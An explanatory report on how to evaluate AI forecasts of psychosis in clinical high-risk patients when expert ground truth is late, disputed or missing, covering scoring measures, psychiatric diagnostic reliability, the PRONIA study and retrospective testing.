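# Checking AI predictions that human experts cannot confirm in time

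## Why expert judgement cannot settle these claims

People sometimes have to act on an AI model's prediction before any human expert can confirm it, as in the early prognosis of mental illness. Suppose a 19-year-old comes to a clinic half believing that classmates are passing messages about them, but still able to doubt it. Psychiatrists call this state clinical high risk (CHR), because psychosis, a loss of contact with reality through delusions or hallucinations, is more likely than usual. A model uses the patient's records to estimate a 60% chance of psychosis within two years. An experienced psychiatrist examines the same patient and puts the chance at 15%. The choice of treatment may depend on which estimate is closer to the truth, and nobody in the clinic can find out that day.

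Experts may be unable to score such a prediction against its ground truth, the correct answer, for three reasons. First, the answer may come too late. In two years it should be clear whether a patient has made the transition to psychosis, meaning that the symptoms have crossed an agreed threshold, but the clinic must decide now. Second, experts may disagree about the answer. After two years, one clinician may diagnose a first psychotic episode and another a severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and further waiting may not resolve the disagreement. Third, the answer may never be available. If the clinic treats the patient and the patient stays well, nobody will learn what would have happened without treatment. Waiting or using old records can overcome delay, but does much less to resolve disputes and cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

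AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups some proposals as contests between AI systems and others as ways to break a hard question into parts that people can judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. A psychosis model is easier to oversee than many systems because most of the correct answers will eventually become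 known, which is not true of "fuzzy" tasks such as judging a research plan.

### Scoring a model by its agreement with experts

An obvious test is to count how often the model agrees with good psychiatrists. This test fails for any model that is better than the psychiatrists, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 200 will develop psychosis. Suppose that experts catch 60% of those 200 and correctly clear 85% of the other 800. (These are round numbers for illustration; the European PRONIA study measured real clinicians.)

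| | Will develop psychosis | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts flag | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Experts clear | 80 | 680 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

When a model is scored by how often it agrees with experts, every expert mistake it corrects lowers its score. A perfect model flags exactly the 200 of 1,000 patients who will fall ill. It agrees with the experts on the 120 they caught and the 680 they rightly cleared, so it scores 80%. A model that copies the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100%.

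Another model might copy all 200 of the experts' errors and make 200 more on patients the experts judged correctly. It would also agree with the experts on 800 cases, but it would be right about only 600 patients. With these experts, a model with an agreement score of 80% could therefore have any true accuracy from 60% to 100%.

Gitau (2026) makes a similar point in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* about software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. A score of 94% against experts' labels shows agreement with one professional consensus, not that the software matches clinical reality 94% of the time. The same caution applies to a Dutch speech program that Landon (2026) describes in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*. Researchers trained it on recordings of people whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with schizophrenia, and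 it then distinguished new patients from healthy controls with 86.2% accuracy. That is decent evidence that the voice carries signs of whatever psychiatrists diagnose. It cannot show that the program detects illness that psychiatrists miss, because their diagnoses were the reference standard, the procedure that a field accepts as giving the correct answer.

### Measures of accuracy

Once outcomes are known, the table gives three common measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom a test flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it clears, 680 of 800, or 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 120 of 240, or 50%. It depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In a general clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients will develop psychosis, the same experts would flag 12 of them along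 with 147 others, and their positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. Accuracy, the share of correct calls, can mislead because a rule that clears everybody would be right about 800 of the 1,000 high-risk patients, the same number as the experts.

Models that give probabilities allow finer measures. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose two patients who later develop psychosis had forecasts of 60% and 30%, and two who stay well had 40% and 10%. The model correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of ill and well patients, so its AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means no ability to rank, and 1 means perfect ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues,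 2024) notes that dividing every forecast by 100 would not change the AUC, because only the order counts, although the people at highest risk would then seem safe.

Checking a model's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, shows whether it overstates or understates risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 patients given a 60% risk of psychosis will develop it. If forecasts for 1,000 patients average 30%, the model predicts 300 cases. If only 200 patients develop psychosis, it has overstated the risk by half.

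The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if psychosis follows and 0.36 if it does not. The four patients give (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.205, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) notes that the range of the score depends on how common the outcome is. Forecasting 20% for every high-risk patient scores 0.16, and forecasting 2% for everyone in the general clinic scores about 0.02, though neither forecast distinguishes between patients.

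Van Calster and colleagues check whether each measure is "proper", meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can score better on average than the correct one. The Brier score is proper, but accuracy usually isn't. If a clinic treats anyone whose risk exceeds 10%, and a group of patients has a true risk of 20%, the correct model flags them all and is right for about one in five. A model that wrongly puts their risk at 5% flags none of them and is right for about four in five.

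### Why one forecast cannot be right or wrong

All these measures need many patients, because one patient's outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Whether or not the 19-year-old develops psychosis, the outcome will be consistent with both the model's 60% and the psychiatrist's 15%.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) goes further and holds that outcomes can never reveal an individual's probability. The paper compares two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. No one could tell the two worlds apart from their weather records. The probability given to an individual also depends on which group they are compared with. The 19-year-old may belong to the people with suspicious ideas, the people with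 a psychotic parent and the people who smoke cannabis, and each group has its own rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) stresses that this problem allows valid methods to give the same person very different risks.

Probability forecasts can be checked as a series. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of a weather forecaster. Rain should fall on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and checking this requires no belief in a "true" probability for any one day. The series must be long. If a forecast of 60% is correct, the share of patients with the predicted outcome will usually be between 30% and 90% in a group of 10, and between 50% and 70% in a group of 100.

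Calibration is also easy to achieve without skill. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Dawid proposes checking calibration within subsets of the forecasts. On odd days alone, the forecast is still 50%, but it rains on either all of those days or none of them. For psychosis, this means checking calibration separately in any group the forecaster could have identified beforehand, such as patients with a family history.

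Subsets can also be used to test a persistent disagreement between a model and a psychiatrist. Roth and colleagues prove that when two forecasters differ widely about many people, outcome data will show that at least one of them is wrong. If the model's forecasts are far above the psychiatrist's for 200 patients, averaging 60% and 15%, the model implies 120 cases and the psychiatrist 30. Any actual count will be far from at least one of these figures, and a count of 70 would be far from both. Whoever was wrong corrects the forecasts for that group, which lowers their squared error, and the comparison repeats until the two nearly agree about nearly everyone. The proof guarantees this agreement, but the forecasts may still be far from the truth, and the procedure cannot begin until some outcomes are known.

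### How far psychiatrists agree

It also assumes that people can agree on what the outcome was, but in psychiatry they often do not. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, tested draft diagnoses for the fifth edition of the main American diagnostic manual at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The trials measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when clinicians agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

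| Diagnosis (adults) | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 |
| Attenuated psychotic symptoms syndrome | 0.46 | 0.001–0.81 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 |

Attenuated psychotic symptoms syndrome is the entry closest to the 19-year-old's condition, but its interval is too wide for the trial to settle whether the diagnosis is reliable. Regier and colleagues called reliability values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers in the 1970s called only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

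Study design may partly explain the low figures. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* compares the 0.46 for schizophrenia with 0.87 in field studies for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, and attributes the gap to likely differences in method: the American trials used no structured interviews, and patients saw the two clinicians at different times. It also cites a meta-analysis in which neither the type of interview nor the choice of manual explained why kappas vary.

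Boberg and colleagues sent written cases, with no interview, to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. That is a reliability of 0.48 on a scale like kappa's, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Years of experience made no significant difference. Nearly all doctors (94%) recognised the bipolar case, but only 37%, 43% and 54% of answers to the three schizophrenia cases matched the study's reference diagnosis. In two of those three cases, another diagnosis got more votes than schizophrenia, so a vote among these doctors would have produced a label that differed from the reference. The reference diagnosis was itself a consensus of senior psychiatrists, which Boberg and colleagues decline to call ground truth.

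These numbers probably overstate the problem for a model that predicts transition to psychosis. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder may still agree that psychosis has begun. The disagreement in the first case, between schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder, is more damaging because the doctors may disagree about whether a belief is a delusion at all.

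### Scoring a model when the experts disagree

Replacing the harshest or most lenient judges would do little to reduce disagreement between experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI system's medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Differences in leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while about 82% was specific to the case.

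Disagreement of this kind makes weak and strong performers look alike. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider cases where a majority vote sets the correct answer. If experts split three to two, another equally good expert will match the majority about 60% of the time, and a coin toss 50%. They also compared AI models with radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists led Google's Gemini 3 by only 0.02 on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. On the images where the five labellers agreed most, the lead was 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise reporting results separately by level of agreement. This helps catch a model that is worse than the experts, but it will not identify one that is better, because it treats unanimous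 experts as correct, and a whole panel can fail to foresee the same patient's psychosis.

Another approach takes experts' disagreement into account when scoring a model. *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, compares a model's predictions with experts' labels while allowing for how much the experts differ among themselves, and *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes similar measures. A good result places the model within, or near the centre of, professional opinion. *Moving Beyond Medical Exam Questions*, by Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), preserves the disagreement by turning clinicians' ratings of each option into probabilities instead of naming one correct answer. This suits questions of judgement, such as whether to admit a patient against their will, but whether someone will develop psychosis is mostly a question of fact, and pooling the experts' doubts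 does not answer it.

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks's *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (2008) recommends using a "fair umpire" to judge the cases where a reference standard disagrees with a new test that may be better. The umpire is further evidence, such as the later course of the illness or the response to treatment, that need not be perfect but must favour neither side. The perfect model and the experts disagree about 200 of the 1,000 patients, with the model alone flagging 80 and the experts alone flagging 120. After two years, all of the 80 have developed psychosis and none of the 120 have. The 80 would have counted as false positives against the experts' verdict, but a new test's false positives may be real cases that the old standard missed, as BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) observes.

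There are few formal rules for replacing one reference standard with another. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found 13 that dealt with establishing a new standard. Latent-class estimation, a statistical method that infers accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests, can sometimes work without a reference standard. When there is a reference standard, it must be applied fairly. For example, the clinicians who decide whether a patient has become psychotic must not know what the model predicted.

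## How well clinicians and models predict psychosis

The reference standard for psychosis is an interview that clinicians repeat over months or years. The studies comparing models with clinicians by this standard, or a similar one, do not show that a model alone predicts better. The best evidence that models predict better comes from PRONIA, a European study in which only 26 patients became psychotic. A combination of three models correctly predicted psychosis in five more of these patients than clinicians did, with the same number of false alarms. Adding the clinicians' forecasts to the models improved the results slightly.

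### Scoring the transition to psychosis

*Guidelines for the prevention of psychosis* (Solmi, Correll and colleagues, 2026) describes the two interviews that dominate the field, the CAARMS and the SIPS. In both, the interviewer gives a score from 0 to 6 for each of unusual beliefs, suspicion, grandiose ideas, hallucinations and disorganised speech. A person can meet the high-risk criteria in three ways. Some, like the 19-year-old, have symptoms that fall short of psychotic intensity. Others have had full psychotic symptoms that stopped too soon to count as an episode. The rest have had a recent sharp fall in functioning and have either a schizotypal personality disorder or a parent or sibling with psychosis.

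The CAARMS and SIPS interviews both record a transition to psychosis when at least one symptom reaches psychotic intensity several times a week. The CAARMS requires this for one week and the SIPS for one month, although the SIPS drops the requirement if the symptom is dangerous or seriously disorganising. A patient who hears voices several times a week for a fortnight has therefore made the transition on the CAARMS but not on the SIPS. The CAARMS also waives its rules on duration and frequency when a doctor has started or increased an antipsychotic, so the recorded outcome depends partly on how the clinic treats the patient. A newer interview, the PSYCHS, merges the two and uses the one-week rule.

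Bonnett, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis*, call the threshold for psychosis necessarily arbitrary but clinically meaningful. They cite a North American study in which 27 of 33 patients who had crossed it still met the criteria for psychosis a year later. However, the same symptoms define both the high-risk state and the outcome. On the SIPS, a patient who starts at 5 is one point from psychotic intensity, compared with three points for a patient who starts at 3. A model can therefore do fairly well just by identifying patients who are already close to the threshold.

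Estimates of how many patients develop psychosis have fallen. The older figures below come from a meta-analysis of 27 studies, which *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* (2026) cites. The newer ones come from a meta-analysis of 130 studies and 9,222 people, which Solmi and colleagues use.

| Time since first assessment | Older estimate | Newer estimate |
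|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 year | 22% | 14% |
| 2 years | 29% | 20% |
| 3 years | 36% | 27% |
| 10 years | – | 35% |

By current estimates, about 27% of people at clinical high risk develop psychosis within three years. This is somewhat above the 22% that Koutsouleris, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) cited in their report on PRONIA, *Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis*. Rates vary widely between clinics. *Clinical and Functional Outcomes of Community-Recruited Individuals at Clinical High-Risk for Psychosis* (2024) reports a rate of 12.1% among people whom researchers found outside the usual clinics. Schultze-Lutter (2026), in *Course of clinical high-risk of psychosis*, reports 32.9% among 246 patients of an early-detection service over a median of four and a half years, even though a fifth of them had not met the high-risk criteria at the start.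 Rates beyond three years are particularly uncertain. Raballo, Poletti and Preti (2026), in *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis*, estimate 37% at four years, with a 95% interval of 2% to 94% under the model that allows for differences between studies.

Many transitions also come late, so a forecast that looks like a false alarm after 18 months may still come true. In the newer meta-analysis, 17% of patients had become psychotic by 18 months, about half the ten-year figure. *Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk* (2025) describes a project re-examining patients from earlier North American studies. Of the first 504, 18% had become psychotic, half of them after the original studies had ended.

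### The PRONIA study

PRONIA recruited 334 patients at seven sites in five countries between 2014 and 2017. Half were at clinical high risk of psychosis, and half had recently developed depression. Researchers saw them every three months for 18 months, then every nine months, for up to three years in all. Twenty-six patients developed psychosis, 23 from the high-risk group and 3 from the depression group, after an average of eight months.

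At the end of the first assessment, a clinician gave a yes-or-no judgment of whether the patient was likely to develop psychosis. Koutsouleris and colleagues then trained several models on data from the same assessment. The clinical-neurocognitive model used 141 variables, including symptoms, daily functioning, childhood adversity and cognitive test scores. Another model used a polygenic risk score, which adds up many small genetic effects linked to schizophrenia, and a third used brain scans. A stacked model combined the forecasts of all three. The researchers also built a workflow that started with the clinical-neurocognitive model and then added the clinician's judgment, the genetic score and the scan, stopping early for patients whose forecast was clear enough. About 41% of patients needed every step.

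To see whether the models would work in a new clinic, the researchers trained them on six sites and tested them on the seventh, repeating this until each site had been the test site. The table gives the results for the 246 patients with at least 18 months of follow-up, including all 26 who developed psychosis. A few patients lacked a clinician's answer, a genetic score or a usable scan.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Transitions caught | False alarms |
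|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 61.5% | 84.9% | 73.2% | 16 | 33 |
| Clinical-neurocognitive model | 84.6% | 66.8% | 75.7% | 22 | 73 |
| Genetic model | 76.0% | 56.2% | 66.1% | 19 | 88 |
| Brain-scan model | 88.0% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 22 | 101 |
| Stacked model (all three) | 80.8% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 21 | 33 |
| Stacked model plus clinicians | 84.6% | 86.4% | 85.5% | 22 | 30 |
| Workflow (models and clinicians) | 84.6% | 87.3% | 85.9% | 22 | 28 |

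Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that predicted none of the 246 patients would become psychotic would score only 50%, even though it would be correct for 89% of them. The workflow flagged 22 of the 26 patients who became psychotic, and 44% of all the patients it flagged became psychotic. Its balanced accuracy of 85.9% is easy to misread as either of these proportions.

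Clinicians and the clinical-neurocognitive model made opposite mistakes. The clinicians were too optimistic and missed ten transitions to psychosis. The model caught six more transitions than they did but raised 40 more false alarms. Which is preferable depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to worry or treat one needlessly, but their overall performance was nearly equal. The AUCs, 0.83 for the model and 0.73 for the clinicians, exaggerate the difference because the clinicians gave only yes-or-no answers. Such answers provide one point on the ROC curve, so their AUC equals their balanced accuracy, whereas the model's AUC draws on every possible threshold. If the clinicians had given probabilities, their AUC might well have been higher, and the researchers could also have checked their calibration.

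The stacked model has a better claim to outperforming the clinicians, because it caught 21 transitions to their 16 with the same number of false alarms, 33. The workflow did best, but it cannot show that a machine outperforms people because it includes the clinicians' answers. Those answers were the most important predictor in the model that added them to the other three sources.

### What 26 cases can show

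The sensitivities are very uncertain because only 26 patients developed psychosis. The clinical-neurocognitive model identified 22 of them, and the clinicians identified 16. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 66% to 94% for the model and 43% to 78% for the clinicians. These intervals overlap, but the overlap alone can't show whether the sensitivities differ, because both sets of predictions were for the same patients.

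A fairer comparison counts only the transitions that one side caught and the other missed. If the model and the clinicians were equally good, each of these patients would be equally likely to favour either side. If the model caught everyone the clinicians caught, plus six more, the split would be six to nil, which would happen by chance, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If the clinicians caught one patient whom the model missed, the same lead of six would mean a split of seven to one, and the probability would rise to 7%, above the usual 5% limit. For the stacked model, which led by five, the probability is at least 6%.

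In Koutsouleris and colleagues' own tests, the clinicians and the single-source models did not differ significantly, but the combined models did clearly better. But those tests compared balanced accuracy across different splits of the data, and splitting the data does not add any transitions. The researchers warn that the 26 cases might happen to be easy ones. The stacked model's results also changed with the sample. When the researchers retrained it on all 334 patients, it caught 18 transitions instead of 21, only two more than the clinicians, and raised 45 false alarms, compared with the clinicians' 44.

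The difference in specificity is much better established, because over 200 patients in the comparison stayed free of psychosis. The Wilson range is 80% to 89% for the clinicians and 60% to 73% for the clinical-neurocognitive model, so the firmest finding about the two is that the model produced more false alarms.

Including patients with depression also made the task easier. A rule that flagged every high-risk patient and no patient with depression would have had a balanced accuracy of 71% across all 334 patients. It would have caught 23 of the 26 transitions to psychosis and wrongly flagged 144 of the other 308 patients. On the same patients, the clinical-neurocognitive model reached 73.0% and the clinicians 73.5%. Much of their accuracy could therefore have come from knowing which group a patient belonged to.

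For someone like the 19-year-old, the results within the high-risk group matter more. In that group, the clinical-neurocognitive model had a sensitivity of 87.0% but a specificity of only 39.6%, so it flagged about 60% of the patients who did not become psychotic. A shortened version with seven variables did about as well on 146 high-risk patients from a separate study in Zurich, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 43.1%. A warning from the model added little information, because 16% of the patients it flagged became psychotic, compared with 11% of the whole group. The model was more useful for identifying patients who were unlikely to become psychotic, as 97% of those it cleared stayed free of psychosis during follow-up.

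A stacked model that used the seven variables and a brain scan did better in Zurich, with a balanced accuracy of 71.3%. The full workflow was not tested on outside datasets because they lacked some of the information it needs. Its advantage over clinicians has therefore been shown only for PRONIA's patients and clinicians. Those clinicians had worked in early detection for about two and a half years on average, which may be less than people expect of experts, although experience made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They also had the results of a long research assessment, and Koutsouleris and colleagues expect forecasts to be worse in a hurried ordinary clinic.

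### Psychiatrists and a model reading the same records

van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, made a more direct comparison, though of a different forecast. Their patients already had a first episode of psychosis, and the question was whether they would be in remission ten weeks later. Twelve psychiatrists and twelve trainees each read the written records of 22 patients, out of 66 in all, and gave a percentage chance of remission. A neural network made forecasts from the same information.

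| | Psychiatrists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Remission of symptoms: accuracy | 52% | 50% |
| Remission of symptoms: AUC | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Remission of symptoms: Brier score | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Good daily functioning: accuracy | 72% | 79% |
| Good daily functioning: AUC | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Good daily functioning: Brier score | 0.17 | 0.17 |

None of the differences between the clinicians and the model was statistically significant. For symptoms, both had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. For functioning, the model's seven-point lead in accuracy could easily be chance, since the 95% range around its 79% accuracy runs from about 67% to 87%. A study of this size could also miss a real advantage for either the clinicians or the model.

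The psychiatrists then saw the model's forecasts and could revise their own. They changed about a quarter of their forecasts, roughly as often for the worse as for the better, and their average accuracy did not improve. Van Dee and colleagues saw more promise in the "hard" cases, which at most three of the eight psychiatrists had judged correctly. The model did better than the psychiatrists on these, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the model detects something they miss, because the researchers picked these cases on the basis that most of the psychiatrists had got them wrong. Almost any other forecaster, even one guessing at random, would tend to look better on them.

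This was not a strong model, and the psychiatrists lacked their usual tools because they could not meet the patients and the records left out family history and past trauma. The patients were also a difficult group, because those who had recovered within four weeks had already left the trial. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024), which presented the model, reported that it could barely rank patients by their ten-week outcome from the first assessment alone, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.64. With data from weeks one, four and six, the AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.74. Some of the information that decides a patient's outcome may not exist yet at the first visit, and in that case neither psychiatrists nor models could forecast much better from the first record.

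### Larger samples and other outcomes

Bonnett and colleagues addressed the shortage of transitions by pooling individual patient records from many studies. Their model draws on 2,909 high-risk people in 20 studies, of whom 359 became psychotic within a year. The model uses three measurements from an ordinary assessment. Each extra point for unusual thought content raises the odds of transition by 32%, and each extra point for disorganised speech raises them by 21%. Each extra point on a 100-point scale of daily functioning lowers them by about 3%. The model also accounts for treatment, but treatment data were missing for 72% of the patients.

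The model has an AUC of 0.68 and a calibration slope of 0.91. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means that high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, so this model's forecasts are slightly too extreme. Both figures come from resampling the patients used to build the model, with a correction for optimism, and the model still needs to be tested on new patients. Bonnett and colleagues did not compare it with clinicians.

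The 0.68 is well below the 0.83 to 0.90 that PRONIA's better models reached. The samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but two explanations seem likely. First, complicated models tend to look more accurate than they are when tested on small samples. Second, everyone in the pooled data had already been classed as high-risk by interview. Among people who seek help, that interview is a good predictor, with an AUC of 0.85 in a meta-analysis that Solmi and colleagues cite, so the remaining differences within the high-risk group are harder to detect.

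Other researchers have predicted a broader outcome than transition to psychosis. Krakowski and Fusar-Poli (2026), in *Predicting long-term poor outcomes in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis*, report on OASIS1000, a study of the electronic health records of 1,000 high-risk patients at a South London service, some followed for up to 21 years. A poor outcome meant a transition to psychosis, a first course of antipsychotics at the dose for a psychotic episode, a first psychiatric admission or suicide. By 14 to 18 years, an estimated 64% of patients had had at least one of these. The model's discrimination was 0.69, almost the same as the pooled model's. Its calibration slope was 1.61. A slope above 1 means that forecasts stay too close to the average, but the 95% interval (0.74 to 2.48) includes the ideal value of 1.

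Outcomes such as prescriptions and admissions are common, matter to patients and appear in records without a research interview. They are weaker as ground truth because they also depend on clinicians' decisions. A model that predicts them well has learned partly how ill patients become and partly how local doctors respond.

Solmi and colleagues describe a calculator that uses health records to estimate the risk of psychosis for anyone in psychiatric care with a non-psychotic disorder, including people who have never had a high-risk interview. Speech analysis is at an earlier stage. Landon describes a Dutch program that measures 88 features of a voice, such as loudness, pauses and intonation, to make a diagnosis. Forecasting is harder, because everyone in a high-risk clinic has some symptoms and the program would have to pick out the minority whose symptoms will get worse. There is some reason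 to try, since disorganised speech was one of the three predictors that the pooled data supported.

### Advice in the 2026 guidelines

Solmi and colleagues, whose panel included Koutsouleris, wrote their guidelines for the World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry and EPI Canada. They consider psychosis the area of psychiatry where clinical prediction has advanced furthest, but they rated every published model for predicting psychosis in high-risk patients at high risk of bias, so the models' reported accuracy may be too high.

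The most common fault was having too many variables for the number of transitions to psychosis. Under the guidelines, a model should have at least 100 cases of the outcome and ideally 20 for each variable. PRONIA's clinical-neurocognitive model had 26 cases for 141 variables, while the pooled model had 359 cases for seven candidate variables and treatment. Many models also used psychotic-like symptoms as predictors when those symptoms are part of the outcome. Only 11 studies had tested a model on an outside group of patients with 100 or more transitions, and only three had assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions than ordinary practice.

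The panel recommends that services use only validated risk calculators, train staff to interpret them and explain risk, and keep a human in the conversation with the patient. Under the guidelines' ethical advice, clinicians should also ask patients whether they want to know their risk, and should prefer models with transparent workings to opaque machine learning. Taken strictly, that preference would rule out an opaque model even if years of outcomes had shown it to be more accurate than any psychiatrist.

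### Why success in diagnosis does not carry over

AI systems have a much stronger record against physicians in diagnosis. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies from 2024 to 2026, and the AI scored higher than the physicians in all of them. For example, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians on 76 real emergency cases. At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians. Ferber and colleagues had two OpenAI models order tests as they worked through emergency records. The models reached the right diagnosis 88% of the time, compared with 78% for physicians.

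These claims of superiority hold for the tasks tested, which were mostly simulated or written cases. In these cases, the patient already had the illness and the correct diagnosis was known. Published teaching cases also contain enough clues to reach the diagnosis, a point made about one of the studies in the *Nature Medicine* comment. A psychiatrist forecasting psychosis cannot assume the available clues are enough, because the outcome may depend on future drug use, stress or treatment.

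Results in the two fields do look similar when people use a model's advice. Three of the eight studies also tested physicians working with the AI, and in each they scored lower than the AI alone, though in one by less than a point. The psychiatrists in van Dee and colleagues' study gained nothing from seeing the model's forecasts. Adding the clinicians' judgement did help in PRONIA, where an algorithm set how much weight it received.

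None of the psychosis models described here is a large language model like those in the recent diagnosis studies, so their modest results do not show how well a current system would do with the same records. Testing one properly will require many more transitions to psychosis than PRONIA had. *Sample Ascertainment and Recruitment Sources in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* (2025) describes an international programme that has collected data from 2,040 high-risk people at 43 sites and has prediction as one of its main aims. If 14% to 20% of them become psychotic, the programme will have roughly 290 to 410 cases for comparing forecasts.

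## Testing on outcomes already recorded

A new study of high-risk patients takes years, but clinics already hold records of people who sought help long ago and have since become psychotic or stayed well. In a retrospective test, researchers remove everything after a chosen date from the records, have a model forecast from what is left, and compare its forecasts with what happened. This can take days instead of years, but it can go wrong in several ways, most of which make the model look more accurate than it is.

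### How the test works

Ford, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator*, tested a London calculator that predicts psychosis from ordinary health records. They applied it to a mental health service in Southeast England in five steps:

1. They chose the patients and the moment of prediction, which was the date of a diagnosis with a non-psychotic or briefly psychotic disorder.
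2. They cut each record at that date. The calculator could use age, gender, ethnicity, the diagnosis, and any mention in the previous six months' notes of 14 symptoms or drugs, such as paranoia, insomnia and cannabis.
3. They froze the model, keeping the weight that the London researchers had given each variable.
4. They calculated a forecast for each of the 63,922 patients with complete data.
5. They scored the forecasts against diagnoses of psychosis made more than three months later. They excluded anyone who received such a diagnosis sooner, because the first diagnosis may simply have been wrong.

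The score was a C-index, a version of the AUC that measures how often the patient who became psychotic first in a pair had the higher forecast. It leaves out pairs whose order is unknown because follow-up ended before the outcome was clear (censoring). The calculator scored 0.71, compared with 0.85 in London. Ford and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences in the patients, the recording habits or the software that read the notes. The Southeast England service generally entered diagnosis codes only when it admitted someone to hospital. As a result, just 39,771 of its 430,746 patients had a psychiatric code, and the researchers had to extract other diagnoses from the notes.

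Researchers need to limit the model's data to what a clinician could have seen on the day of the prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn about discharge codes, notes that staff wrote later and test results that had not yet come back. A database may file these under the right visit even though nobody could have used them at the time. Researchers also need to freeze the model before the test, because if they move the warning threshold after seeing the results, they are no longer testing the model that a clinic would receive.

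### Choosing the test patients

Researchers should test a model on patients they did not use to build it, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of the patients it was built on. The simplest method is a random split, where researchers build the model on some patients and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits. For example, researchers can divide the patients into ten parts and use each part to test a model built on the other nine. Both methods are forms of internal validation, because the test patients come from the same clinics and years as the patients used to build the model, and the same staff interviewed them.

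A split by site holds back whole clinics, which shows whether a model depends on the habits or equipment of one place. PRONIA's researchers held back each of their seven sites in turn. Koutsouleris and colleagues call this "internal-external validation", because the model is rebuilt for each test and all the sites follow one study's protocol.

Researchers can split the data by date, building the model on earlier patients and testing it on later ones, as would happen if a clinic adopted it. This can reveal changes over time. Estimates of the two-year risk of psychosis have fallen from 29% to 20%, so a model trained on the older rate would overstate the average risk today by almost half. A random split would hide this problem by mixing earlier and later patients.

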